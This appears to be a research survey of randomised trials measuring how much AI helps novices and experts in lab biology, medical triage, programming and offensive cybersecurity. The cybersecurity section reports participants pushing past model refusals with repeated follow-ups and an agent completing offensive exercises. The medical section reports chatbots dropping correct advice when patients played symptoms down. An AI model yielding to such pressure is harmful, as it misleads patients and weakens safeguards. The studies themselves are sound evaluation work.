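Some of that disappointment probably came from the DNA assembly task. Hong and colleagues found that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the controls but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

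### The recount of November 2026

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out how much damage the wrong answers had done. They published the analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, on 6 November 2026.

The researchers started with one decision in the DNA assembly task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way to join them. Language models should have been most likely to help here, because someone could work out the answer with only the sequences and a computer. The researchers could also easily check afterwards what each person had chosen.

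In the original data, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for any materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to assemble the DNA correctly, so the other 44 seemed to have had the right plan but lacked the laboratory skill to carry it out.

But "asked for the correct ones" meant only that the correct pieces were somewhere in the order. Many people had also ordered wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues looked up what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, including the four whom the original count had already marked as wrong. Another four had the right combination but an unsuitable method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked.

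| AI group | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a plan that could not work | 4 | 31 |
| Had a plan that could work | 56 | 29 |
| Had a workable plan but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

The same 48 people failed in both counts, but the reasons differ. In the original count, 92 percent of them had a workable plan and failed at the bench. In the recount, only 35 percent did, and the other 65 percent had a plan that would have failed even if an expert had carried it out.

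Rodriguez and colleagues write that the success rate at the bench could be "as high as 41%", and there is good reason to treat this as an upper estimate. The 31 people with unworkable plans never had a fair test of their laboratory skills, and some would surely have failed even with a good plan. The 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful or knowledgeable than the rest, which would also have helped them at the bench.

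If the 31 people had received a workable plan and then succeeded at the same 41 percent rate as the others, about 13 more people would have completed the task, bringing the AI group's success rate to 32 percent. If they had succeeded half as often as the others, the rate would have been 24 percent. If all of them had failed at the bench anyway, it would have stayed at 16 percent. The control group's rate was 18 percent, so good advice on this one decision could have turned the AI group's small deficit into a substantial uplift or made no difference.

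Judging people by their last attempt adds some uncertainty. A participant who failed at the bench with a good plan and then switched to a bad one counts as someone who chose badly. Someone who found the right plan only on the final day counts as a failure at the bench after a single try. With only 29 people, chance alone also leaves a range of about 26 to 59 percent.

The recount weakens two of the trial's original findings. "Requested the correct materials" was one of the 22 steps on which the AI group was ahead, but for DNA assembly it evidently measured something much easier than choosing correctly. The finding that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates has the same weakness. Only a recount of the controls' notebooks would show whether AI led people to choose worse than they would have with a search engine.

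A novice might make a wrong choice because the model gave bad advice, but also because they left out sequences that the model needed or misread a correct answer. The conversations show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues had expected models to answer this question correctly if they had enough context, so some of the bad advice may have resulted from novices leaving out context.

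They also compared the mid-2025 models with 2026 models, which no longer made several of the earlier models' serious mistakes and coped much better with poorly written prompts. The improvement on poor prompts may matter more for novices, who cannot easily learn to ask like an expert. A model that answers a vague question well, or asks for the missing information, reduces the disadvantage of not knowing what to ask.

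Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial with more advanced models could find greater uplift. This seems likely for DNA assembly, but better advice on one decision would not necessarily change the main outcome by much. If it doubled the number of people in the AI group who completed the core sequence, from four to eight, the completion rate would be 10.4 percent, compared with 6.6 percent among the controls. A trial of the same size would usually fail to detect a difference that small. Newer models might also help with the other tasks.

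SecureBio has an interest in the result because it develops the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks whose value for predicting novices' performance the trial called into question. Hong and colleagues also thank Jon Sanders and Nelly Mak, two of the recount's authors, for help with the trial and comments on the paper. But the recount relies on what people wrote in their notebooks at the time, which another team could check.

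### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The recount is relevant to an older argument about whether a lack of *tacit knowledge* among people who might misuse biology protects the public, and whether AI weakens that protection. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is gained by practice and hard to put into words.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, not from reading. Delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and a sense of how things should look or feel, and a model trained on text has little access to either. The Hindustan Times article similarly says that a scientist must know what went wrong in a failed experiment and how to fix it in the next one, which a textbook alone can't teach. If this is right, a model could score very well on written questions and still add little to what a novice can do, which is consistent with the trial's main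 result.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio with four colleagues and drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They point out that "tacit knowledge" can refer to any know-how an experiment requires. They argue that some misuse would need only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard. Mak also co-wrote the recount, which appeared nine days later and supports their view.

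The two sides are partly arguing about different things because the term covers several skills. These include keeping a steady hand, recognizing unhealthy cells and working out what went wrong, and a novice may learn one much sooner than another.

Manual skill seems to have been a smaller obstacle than many people expected. About four in five participants learned to measure liquids accurately without a teacher. More than half of the controls kept cells alive through the required generations, which takes sterile technique and judging cells by eye, skills that scientists usually learn from a mentor. Five controls completed the core sequence with neither a mentor nor AI. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that such skills can only pass from person to person, although half of the participants had backgrounds in biological subjects and may have had a head start.

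It also suggests that the internet had lowered the barrier before language models arrived. Revill and Jefferson argued in earlier work on bioterrorism that information and communications technology had helped to partly erode tacit knowledge. A video shows a movement that a written protocol can only describe. That would explain why participants valued YouTube so highly. It would also leave AI with less to add, since both groups could watch the same videos.

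Still, more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though they had a free laboratory, suitable equipment and unlimited attempts. A person working alone would also have to find a place to work and obtain the materials, which the trial left out. The failure rate is fair evidence for Olvera's side. Bad plans account for many of the failures at DNA assembly, but 17 people in the AI group had a workable plan and still failed, and most participants in both groups never produced the virus.

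Those low rates reflect a lack of time as well as skill. The typical control participant took about 45 days to succeed with the cells, which left less than two weeks for the virus. The RNA task opened only in the 23rd of the 39 sessions. More participants might have finished with another two months, and a determined person outside a trial would not have to stop after eight weeks.

Whether novices need tacit knowledge and whether AI can supply it are separate questions. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, asks whether AI lowers the tacit knowledge barrier at the bench, where people make many small decisions that never appear in a published method. The cell culture results suggest that AI can help a little, since participants who had it needed fewer attempts. The models may have helped them work out what had gone wrong, or just given them better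 instructions at the start.

The paper on the Los Alamos pilot recommends a design that could separate these possibilities by dividing a task into independent segments, so that a participant who fails one can still attempt the next. In the DNA assembly task, participants could first make their own choice and then receive a correct plan before starting work at the bench. The first segment would test the models' advice and the second would test participants' skill at the bench, so researchers would not have to reconstruct the difference from notebooks a year later.

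## Trials with patients and doctors

Medical trials allow a cleaner comparison than most biology trials because researchers can give the same written cases to a model alone, to people with the model and to people without it. Doctors can agree on the right answers beforehand, and the task involves no physical work, so the model can attempt all of it. Researchers can then use the same questions to measure how much the model helps people and how far people with the model differ from the model alone.

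### 1,298 members of the public

Bean and colleagues made this comparison with ten everyday scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice.

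The trial ran in 2024 and was published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most controls used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without a user.

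| | Control group | People with a model | Models alone (average) | Uplift | Gap to the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 47% | under 34.5% | 94.9% | below −12 points | over 60 points |
| Chose the right level of care | about 43% | under 44.2% | 56.3% | about 0 | over 12 points |

The control group's 47 percent comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. The 43 percent is the average for all four groups, which did not differ significantly on that question, so the models didn't help people choose the right care. People named relevant conditions significantly less often with a model than without one.

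The 60-point gap may overstate the loss. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so an answer that named more conditions had a better chance. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have named more when they worked alone. Participants and models each chose exactly one level of care, and on that question the gap was about a fifth as large. For Llama 3, it was too small to be statistically significant.

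### Where the right answers got lost

The conversations show how often each model mentioned a relevant condition to the person using it.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

On average, the models' success rate fell from about 95 to 69 percent when they had to rely on what participants told them. It then fell by about half, to less than 34.5 percent, between the conversation and the participant's final answer. In the earlier probability model, q was about 0.7 and u about 0.5. The larger loss, in both percentage points and proportion, came after the model had mentioned a right answer.

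Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two people with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages, but only the second mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The paper presents this as an example of inconsistent answers, but a sudden onset points to bleeding around the brain. A doctor would know that and the first person probably did not, though GPT-4o could also have asked how the headache started.

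The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In another, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Because the scoring did not penalise wrong conditions, someone who listed every condition the model suggested would have been right about 69 percent of the time, twice as often as the participants were.

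Some participants handled the models well. One held back a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestions. Another, whose scenario involved kidney stones, reached the right conclusion after correcting Llama 3's misreading of the symptoms. Others relied on the model's manner, including one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The trial's conditions may have made the results worse than they would be in ordinary use. Participants were acting out an illness for £2.25, so they had little reason to keep asking questions. Someone with real symptoms might ask more, but might also be too frightened to describe the symptoms clearly. The Decoder points out that the researchers used the models through APIs, without the instructions that consumer products add to guide a conversation, and did not test reasoning models.

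### Simulated users

A trial with 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheaper way to predict its results. Exam questions did not predict them when Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from a medical licensing benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while the people using it scored below 20 percent in the trial.

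They also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the two questions.

| | Real participants | Simulated participants | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | 60.7% | 94.9% |
| Chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | 57.3% | 56.3% |

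The simulation reproduced a little over half of the loss on naming conditions and none of the loss on level of care. It also poorly predicted which scenarios real participants would find hard. When simulated participants did 10 points better on one scenario than another, real participants typically did only 2 or 3 points better on level of care, and no better on naming conditions. Simulated participants also varied less than real ones. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated participants chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

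A newer, more capable model than GPT-4o would not necessarily play a user better. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) had models write the user's next message after an assistant's answer. In one family of models, accuracy on school mathematics rose with model size from 41.6 to 96.8 percent, but the share of messages that followed up on the answer stayed near zero. The models got no instructions on how to behave as a user, so careful prompting might raise that share, as some further training did.

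Simulated participants may also exaggerate the effects of a treatment. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but often with larger effects than people showed, and sometimes with significant results where the original study had found none. GPT-4 reproduced only 46 to 63 percent of the interaction effects, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Whether AI helps novices more than experts is a question about an interaction, not a main effect, so a simulated uplift trial would be an especially poor way to answer it.

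*MedRoundsQA* (2026) argues more narrowly for simulation as an inexpensive stage of testing before human studies. It had doctors in training and models question the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors diagnosed 48 percent of the cases correctly, compared with 27 percent for the models, and needed 40 percent fewer turns. For this comparison, the simulated patient only has to behave the same way for everyone, which is much easier than behaving like a member of the public.

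Scripts can also isolate the effect of one habit of real users, playing down symptoms. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului*, a Romanian news report, describes a British study in which five free chatbots advised fictional patients with signs of sleep apnoea. The chatbots maintained their advice to see a doctor in all 350 conversations where the patient accepted it, but in only 225 of 350 where the patient had the same symptoms and played them down. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found a similar effect in borderline cases when family or friends minimised the symptoms. A user can therefore get a correct answer and then cause the model to change it by arguing.

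### Newer models and interviews led by the AI

Later studies with the public suggest that changing how the model conducts the conversation can recover some of the loss. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a health assistant. In one version, users led the conversation, as they would with an ordinary chatbot. The other four asked either a doctor's standard questions or questions the model chose itself before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

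The researchers checked the lists against diagnoses that some users later reported receiving from a health professional. On average, the four interviewing versions were 27.57 percent more accurate than the user-led version. Standard questions and the model's own questions were about equally accurate, at 77.5 and 72.1 percent. The versions differed in their instructions, so a product's setup can account for part of the accuracy lost when people describe a problem.

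These percentages measure how often the AI's list of five diagnoses included the right one. They correspond to the middle stage of the Oxford trial, where the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations. They don't measure what users concluded, which is the stage where that trial's participants lost the most accuracy. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show uplift.

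Other studies of AI-led conversations have similar limits. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, 2026) reports that Google's AMIE interviewed patients before urgent-care appointments and that its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases. All of the patients used AMIE and then saw a doctor. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred an assistant that asked for missing context over the standard model, but their preference doesn't show that its answers were more accurate.

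None of these studies shows whether the gap has narrowed for the public, because none compares people's own conclusions with the model's. But a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes a trial that compares people using DeepSeek with DeepSeek alone, with doctors and with people using a search engine.

Users with some training can benefit a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it. On one case, a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero. The students probably knew enough to describe a case properly and recognise a plausible diagnosis, although they could seldom think of it unaided.

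### Doctors with GPT-4, and a redesign

In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, and that doctors with GPT-4 scored significantly lower than GPT-4 alone. This was surprising because doctors should be better than the public both at describing a case and at judging the answer. One proposed explanation was that the doctors had too little skill and experience in prompting the model.

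In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring to test a different way for doctors to work with AI. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions but did not retrain it. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss this with the AI before giving a final answer. In one group the AI gave its analysis first, and in the other the doctor did.

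| | Goh and colleagues (2024) | Everett and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% (median) | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | No significant improvement | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) |
| AI alone | 92% (median) | 87% (median 89.5%) |

Both groups in the later trial did significantly better than doctors without AI, and the gap between them and the AI alone shrank to between 2 and 5 points. Everett and colleagues credit the redesign, since the AI alone was no better than before. Two changes probably helped. A researcher showed participants how to paste in the whole case, so the AI received everything it needed even if the doctor was poor at prompting. The summary also pointed out where the AI and the doctor disagreed, although it appeared automatically only for the group in which the doctor went first and was optional for the other.

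The trial can't separate these changes from others. No group used ordinary GPT-4, and only 8 percent of the doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial. The scores without AI came from the first answers of the group in which the doctor went first, so some of that group's improvement may have come from reconsidering their answers. The score for the AI alone comes from 30 responses, which is too few to show that the doctors matched it.

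The order affected the AI as well as the doctors. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. The AI had evidently been influenced by answers it had been told to ignore, which made it less useful as a second opinion. Among the doctors who went first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI.

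A trial from April 2026 suggests that better models have not closed the gap between doctors using AI and AI working alone. In the trial, reported in the extended version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Each doctor did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. They did better with AI than without it but still scored below leading models working alone.

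In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctors left out of their plans. Doctors who used it exchanged only 1.8 messages with it on average, and some didn't use it at all. The scoring probably widened the gap, because any action that a plan implied but did not state counted as an omission, and a busy doctor may not write down routine advice. But the doctors and the models had nearly identical instructions to be complete.

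### When a pair can beat the better partner

None of these trials found human-AI synergy. In another trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on treatment decisions, but the doctors using it took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

This agrees with the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task than they were, as it was in the trials with doctors. *AI Consilium* adds that meta-analyses published in 2026 found varied results for people working with language models, so an average poorly predicts the result for any one task.

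The form of the answer may explain some of this variation. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4. A treatment plan is a list, and two partners who forget different things can produce a better list together. Suppose that a model includes 80 percent of the necessary actions and a doctor 60 percent, and that their omissions are unrelated. The combined list will include

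1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.92

or 92 percent of them. If the task is instead to choose one diagnosis, and the same two partners are right 80 and 60 percent of the time, they can't simply add their answers together. They can exceed 80 percent only if they have some way of telling who is right when they disagree.

A single wrong step can ruin a laboratory protocol, so adding the novice's ideas to the model's would help only if the additions were mostly harmless. Synergy in this kind of technical work probably depends on a person who can recognise the model's mistakes, as it does in diagnosis.

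Designers can also build a system around the partners' different strengths. Everett and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Wilder and colleagues trained a model to detect breast cancer in tissue samples. The model was trained to be most effective where pathologists were weakest and to learn when to defer to them. Models can also be paired with each other. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models from different companies that reviewed each other's plans did better than models from one company reviewing their own, as long as a strong model did the final review. If this also works for technical tasks, a second model could give a novice some of the checking that an expert would provide.

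### What carries over to technical tasks

A patient has information that the model lacks. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's experience and the organised case that a medical benchmark supplies. Even strong models have difficulty getting this information from a person. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), 14 models scored an average of 26.4 points lower when they had to question a patient than when they could look the information up in medical records.

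In many technical tasks, much less information should be lost before it reaches the model, because the user can paste in a written biology question and an agent can open a data file itself. That may be one reason Zhang and colleagues' novices matched the average model on the pathogen test, while Bean and colleagues' participants scored far below their models.

A novice at a laboratory bench is more like a patient, because only the novice can see that a flask has turned cloudy or remember leaving it out overnight, and may not know that either fact matters. The medical results are therefore better evidence about troubleshooting in a laboratory than about answering questions on a computer. They also suggest that an assistant could get this information by asking about the flask, even if the novice would not have volunteered it.

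Users are likely to have the same difficulty choosing among a model's suggestions wherever they can't test them, but technical work often provides a test. A script that fails returns an error message, and dead cells show that something went wrong, though not what. Bean and colleagues' participants never learned whether an answer was right and had no second attempt. A novice doing technical work with several weeks and a strong motive would get feedback and could try again, so they should usually miss fewer of the model's right answers than the trial's participants did.

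## Trials in programming and computer security

An error message is especially useful to a novice because it usually identifies the line where the program stopped, and the novice can paste it back to the model within seconds without understanding it. Feedback from a laboratory experiment may take days and is rarely as specific.

As agents take over the debugging, the user's skill should have less effect on the result, and people working with the model should score closer to what the model scores alone. Trials in programming and security partly support this prediction. Most of the exceptions involve mistakes that produce no error message, or an agent that responds to an error message incorrectly.

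### What an error message is worth

Suppose that each attempt at a program is right with probability c, and that a share e of the wrong attempts fail visibly. The user pastes every visible failure back and tries again, but accepts any program that runs. If the attempts are independent and the user never runs out of time, the probability of ending up with a right program is

c ÷ [c + (1 − c)(1 − e)]

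The table uses invented numbers for a novice and a skilled user, who gets better first attempts by describing the task better.

| Mistakes that are visible | Novice (c = 0.3) | Skilled user (c = 0.6) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Nine in ten | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Both users benefit as soon as some mistakes are visible, but the difference between them hardly shrinks until nearly all mistakes are visible. It would shrink even less if the skilled user also noticed some of the silent mistakes. The formula overstates both users' success because it again assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

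### Eight novices and a script that already ran

Bo and colleagues studied eight novices who used ChatGPT to repair a script that predicts whether a person has a high income. The participants were students at a Canadian university who had some experience of building machine-learning models but were not experts. Each had an hour. The researchers had planted three problems: the model could become so complex that it memorised its training examples, the script did not shuffle the data before splitting it into training and test sets, and one income group was much rarer than the other. The script still ran with all three, so hardly any of the mistakes were visible. Participants did not know how many problems there were or which measure of success to watch.

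Everyone fixed or tried to fix at least one problem, including four people who dealt with two and two who dealt with all three. The researchers scored each script on new data from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more of the high earners and wrongly flagging fewer other people. The original script scored 0.16, and the best possible score was about 0.32. The participants' scripts scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one person made the script worse.

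This is easy to do without noticing. A script that labels everybody a low earner is right about most people in the data, because most of them are low earners, but it scores 0 on the researchers' measure. Many participants had trouble deciding which measure to look at, and they could not find out from the computer.

Four of the five best scorers led the conversation in at least half of their exchanges with ChatGPT. They started with a guess about the cause of the problem and asked, for example, which settings matter most for that type of model. Others asked what was wrong with the code and struggled to sort through the suggestions, sometimes more than ten, in the time they had.

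Leading the conversation was risky when a participant's guess was wrong, as it was for the one who asked for unnecessary rescaling code. Bo and colleagues saw no extreme flattery from ChatGPT, but found that it did not firmly correct participants' mistaken ideas. A script with unnecessary rescaling still runs, so the participant got no error message either. All eight participants believed they had learned something, but in interviews they mostly described details such as the names of settings. Their confidence in their debugging skills did not improve.

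Scores correlated strongly (0.93) with results on a five-question machine learning quiz, but not with participants' own ratings of their experience. With only eight participants, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.65, which would still be strong. The study had no control group and did not test ChatGPT alone, so it measured neither uplift nor the gap between ChatGPT alone and ChatGPT helping a person. The results suggest that knowledge matters a great deal when the code already runs.

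### Two students and eight models

By contrast, a study of preterm birth appears to show that people with little experience can match experts if a model writes the code. In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) had eight models write programs for four prediction tasks from earlier scientific competitions. A graduate student and a high-school student gave each model a single prompt per task, according to Live Science's *AI-written code can beat humans at biomedical analysis, some studies find*.

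Four of the eight models produced no working program. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, completed seven of eight assignments (four tasks, each in both R and Python). The table compares the best model-written program for each task with the human teams that entered the competitions.

| Task | Best model | Median team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of pregnancy from blood samples (error in weeks) | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
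| Length of pregnancy from the placenta (error in weeks) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| Preterm birth (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Early preterm birth (same scale) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The models matched or roughly matched the median team on all four tasks and beat the best team on one. On the two preterm birth tasks, however, the median team did only slightly better than guessing. The "best model" is also the best of several programs, and someone without the test results would not have known which to choose. The teams had an advantage in most of the competitions because they could use extra data or feedback from earlier submissions.

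The students played a small part. The prompts specified the source and size of the data, the outcome to predict, the division into training and test sets, and the measure of accuracy. Senior researchers had conceived the study, and two of its authors with expertise in R and Python reviewed the output. When a program failed, nobody fixed it or reported the error to the model. The study was therefore close to a test of the models alone, with expert instructions, and it had no comparison group of students working without a model.

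The results indicate how much debugging could add. Among the four models that produced anything usable, 14 of 16 R programs worked, but only 7 of 16 Python programs did. The failures included attempts to load software packages that did not exist and to use variables that were not in the data. Such mistakes usually stop a program with an error message, which a high-school student could have pasted back to the model or an agent could have read itself.

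### The same users with a chat assistant and an agent

In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues tested what happens when the tool does the debugging. They recruited 20 students who had never used a coding agent but regularly used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and answers questions in a chat. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with an agent called OpenHands, in random order, on tasks of the same type.

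The students solved 25 percent of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60 percent with the agent (about 5 and 12 people out of 20), a statistically significant difference. Those who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes on the task with Copilot and 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent. Including the agent's working time, the total was 27.9 minutes, so the agent reduced the students' effort without making the work faster.

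Better prompts probably don't explain the improvement, because participants typically pasted the researchers' task description into both tools. The main difference was that students using Copilot then had to install the right software, run the code and report any errors, while the agent did most of this itself. One student needed about eight minutes just for the installation. However, Chen and colleagues did not isolate the effect of letting the tool run code, and the agent could also search the files and the web.

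Of these students, 95 percent rated their Python skills as intermediate or better, so they were not novices at programming. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks that existing agents had not solved, so a success rate of 60 percent suggests that the students and the agent did better together than an agent would have alone. But an agent that fails once may succeed on another attempt, and the researchers did not report running OpenHands without a student.

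A second trial, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), measured skill directly by giving 54 computer science students a quiz on web programming. The students then had 50 minutes to build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half of them, chosen at random, used an agent that edited the code. The other half used a chatbot that could not see the code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

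With the chatbot, students who had done better on the quiz built more accurate games. With the agent, quiz scores did not predict accuracy, and students at all levels did well. This is the clearest evidence that agents reduce the importance of skill, at least for a first result. About 79 percent of the 152 prompts to the agent just repeated the researchers' requirements, and only about 4 percent were attempts to debug. The agent was therefore working mostly from the researchers' own words and doing its own debugging, nearly as it would have alone, which helps explain why the students' skill mattered less.

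Two features of the trial probably exaggerate this effect. Balepur and colleagues restricted the chatbot so that its users had to write code, which made it much less helpful than an ordinary chat assistant. The game was also easy enough for the agent that nearly everybody scored highly, which left little room for skill to make a difference. On a task that the agent often got wrong, the better programmers might again have scored higher than the others.

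Skill still predicted how well students understood their code. Those with the agent did much worse on questions about code they had submitted minutes earlier, and even those who checked each changed file scored below the chatbot group's average. The researchers then took the agent away and asked everyone to add features to the game with only the restricted chatbot. The agent group did slightly better because it started from better code, but it did worse once the researchers adjusted for this. A novice with an agent may therefore do as well as an expert until something goes wrong that the agent can't fix.

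### Experienced developers

Professional programmers have more to lose from a poor assistant because they already do the work well. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether each task allowed AI. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it and afterwards believed they had needed 80, but they actually needed 119.

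METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, and the direction reversed.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is statistically significant, and METR considers them unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The missing developers and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, so METR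 believes the true speedup is larger than its estimates.

The original slowdown is less certain than its headline figure suggests. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) re-analyzes the same data with a method suited to small samples and gets an interval from −0.2 to +41.6 percent, which just includes zero. It also calculates that AI could have helped on between 2.6 and 82.1 percent of the tasks. The range is so wide because each task was done only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. For the same reason, the average uplift in any trial of this kind doesn't show how many people the AI helped.

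These trials measured how long tasks took, and the developers could presumably have finished most of them without AI, so the results don't show whether an agent would let a novice finish the same work. The developers were wrong about whether AI had helped them even after weeks of using it, so participants' opinions are a poor substitute for a control group in trials with novices too. But control groups are becoming harder to maintain as people get used to agents.

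### A security trial and its repeat with agents

The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial of AI assistance in computer security. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 157 people three multi-stage exercises between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

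Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. Novices who finished an exercise did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant either, and it excludes everyone who did not finish.

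The larger uplift for novices fits the idea that AI replaces some of a user's skill, but the evidence is weak. If each group contained about 40 novices and around 30 percent of them succeeded, chance alone would typically shift the difference in success rates between the groups by 10 percentage points. The 13-point difference between the two uplifts is even less certain.

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of how an agent affects novices' entry into security exercises, similarly attributes the agent's benefit to structured orientation. Help at the start raises the completion rate only if people can also manage the later stages, and on the harder exercises they could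 not. Some of the difficulty came from the AI refusing requests. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and about a fifth of the AI group needed three or more follow-ups to get past refusals.

RAND then gave the same exercises to an agent, Claude Code, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had had eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

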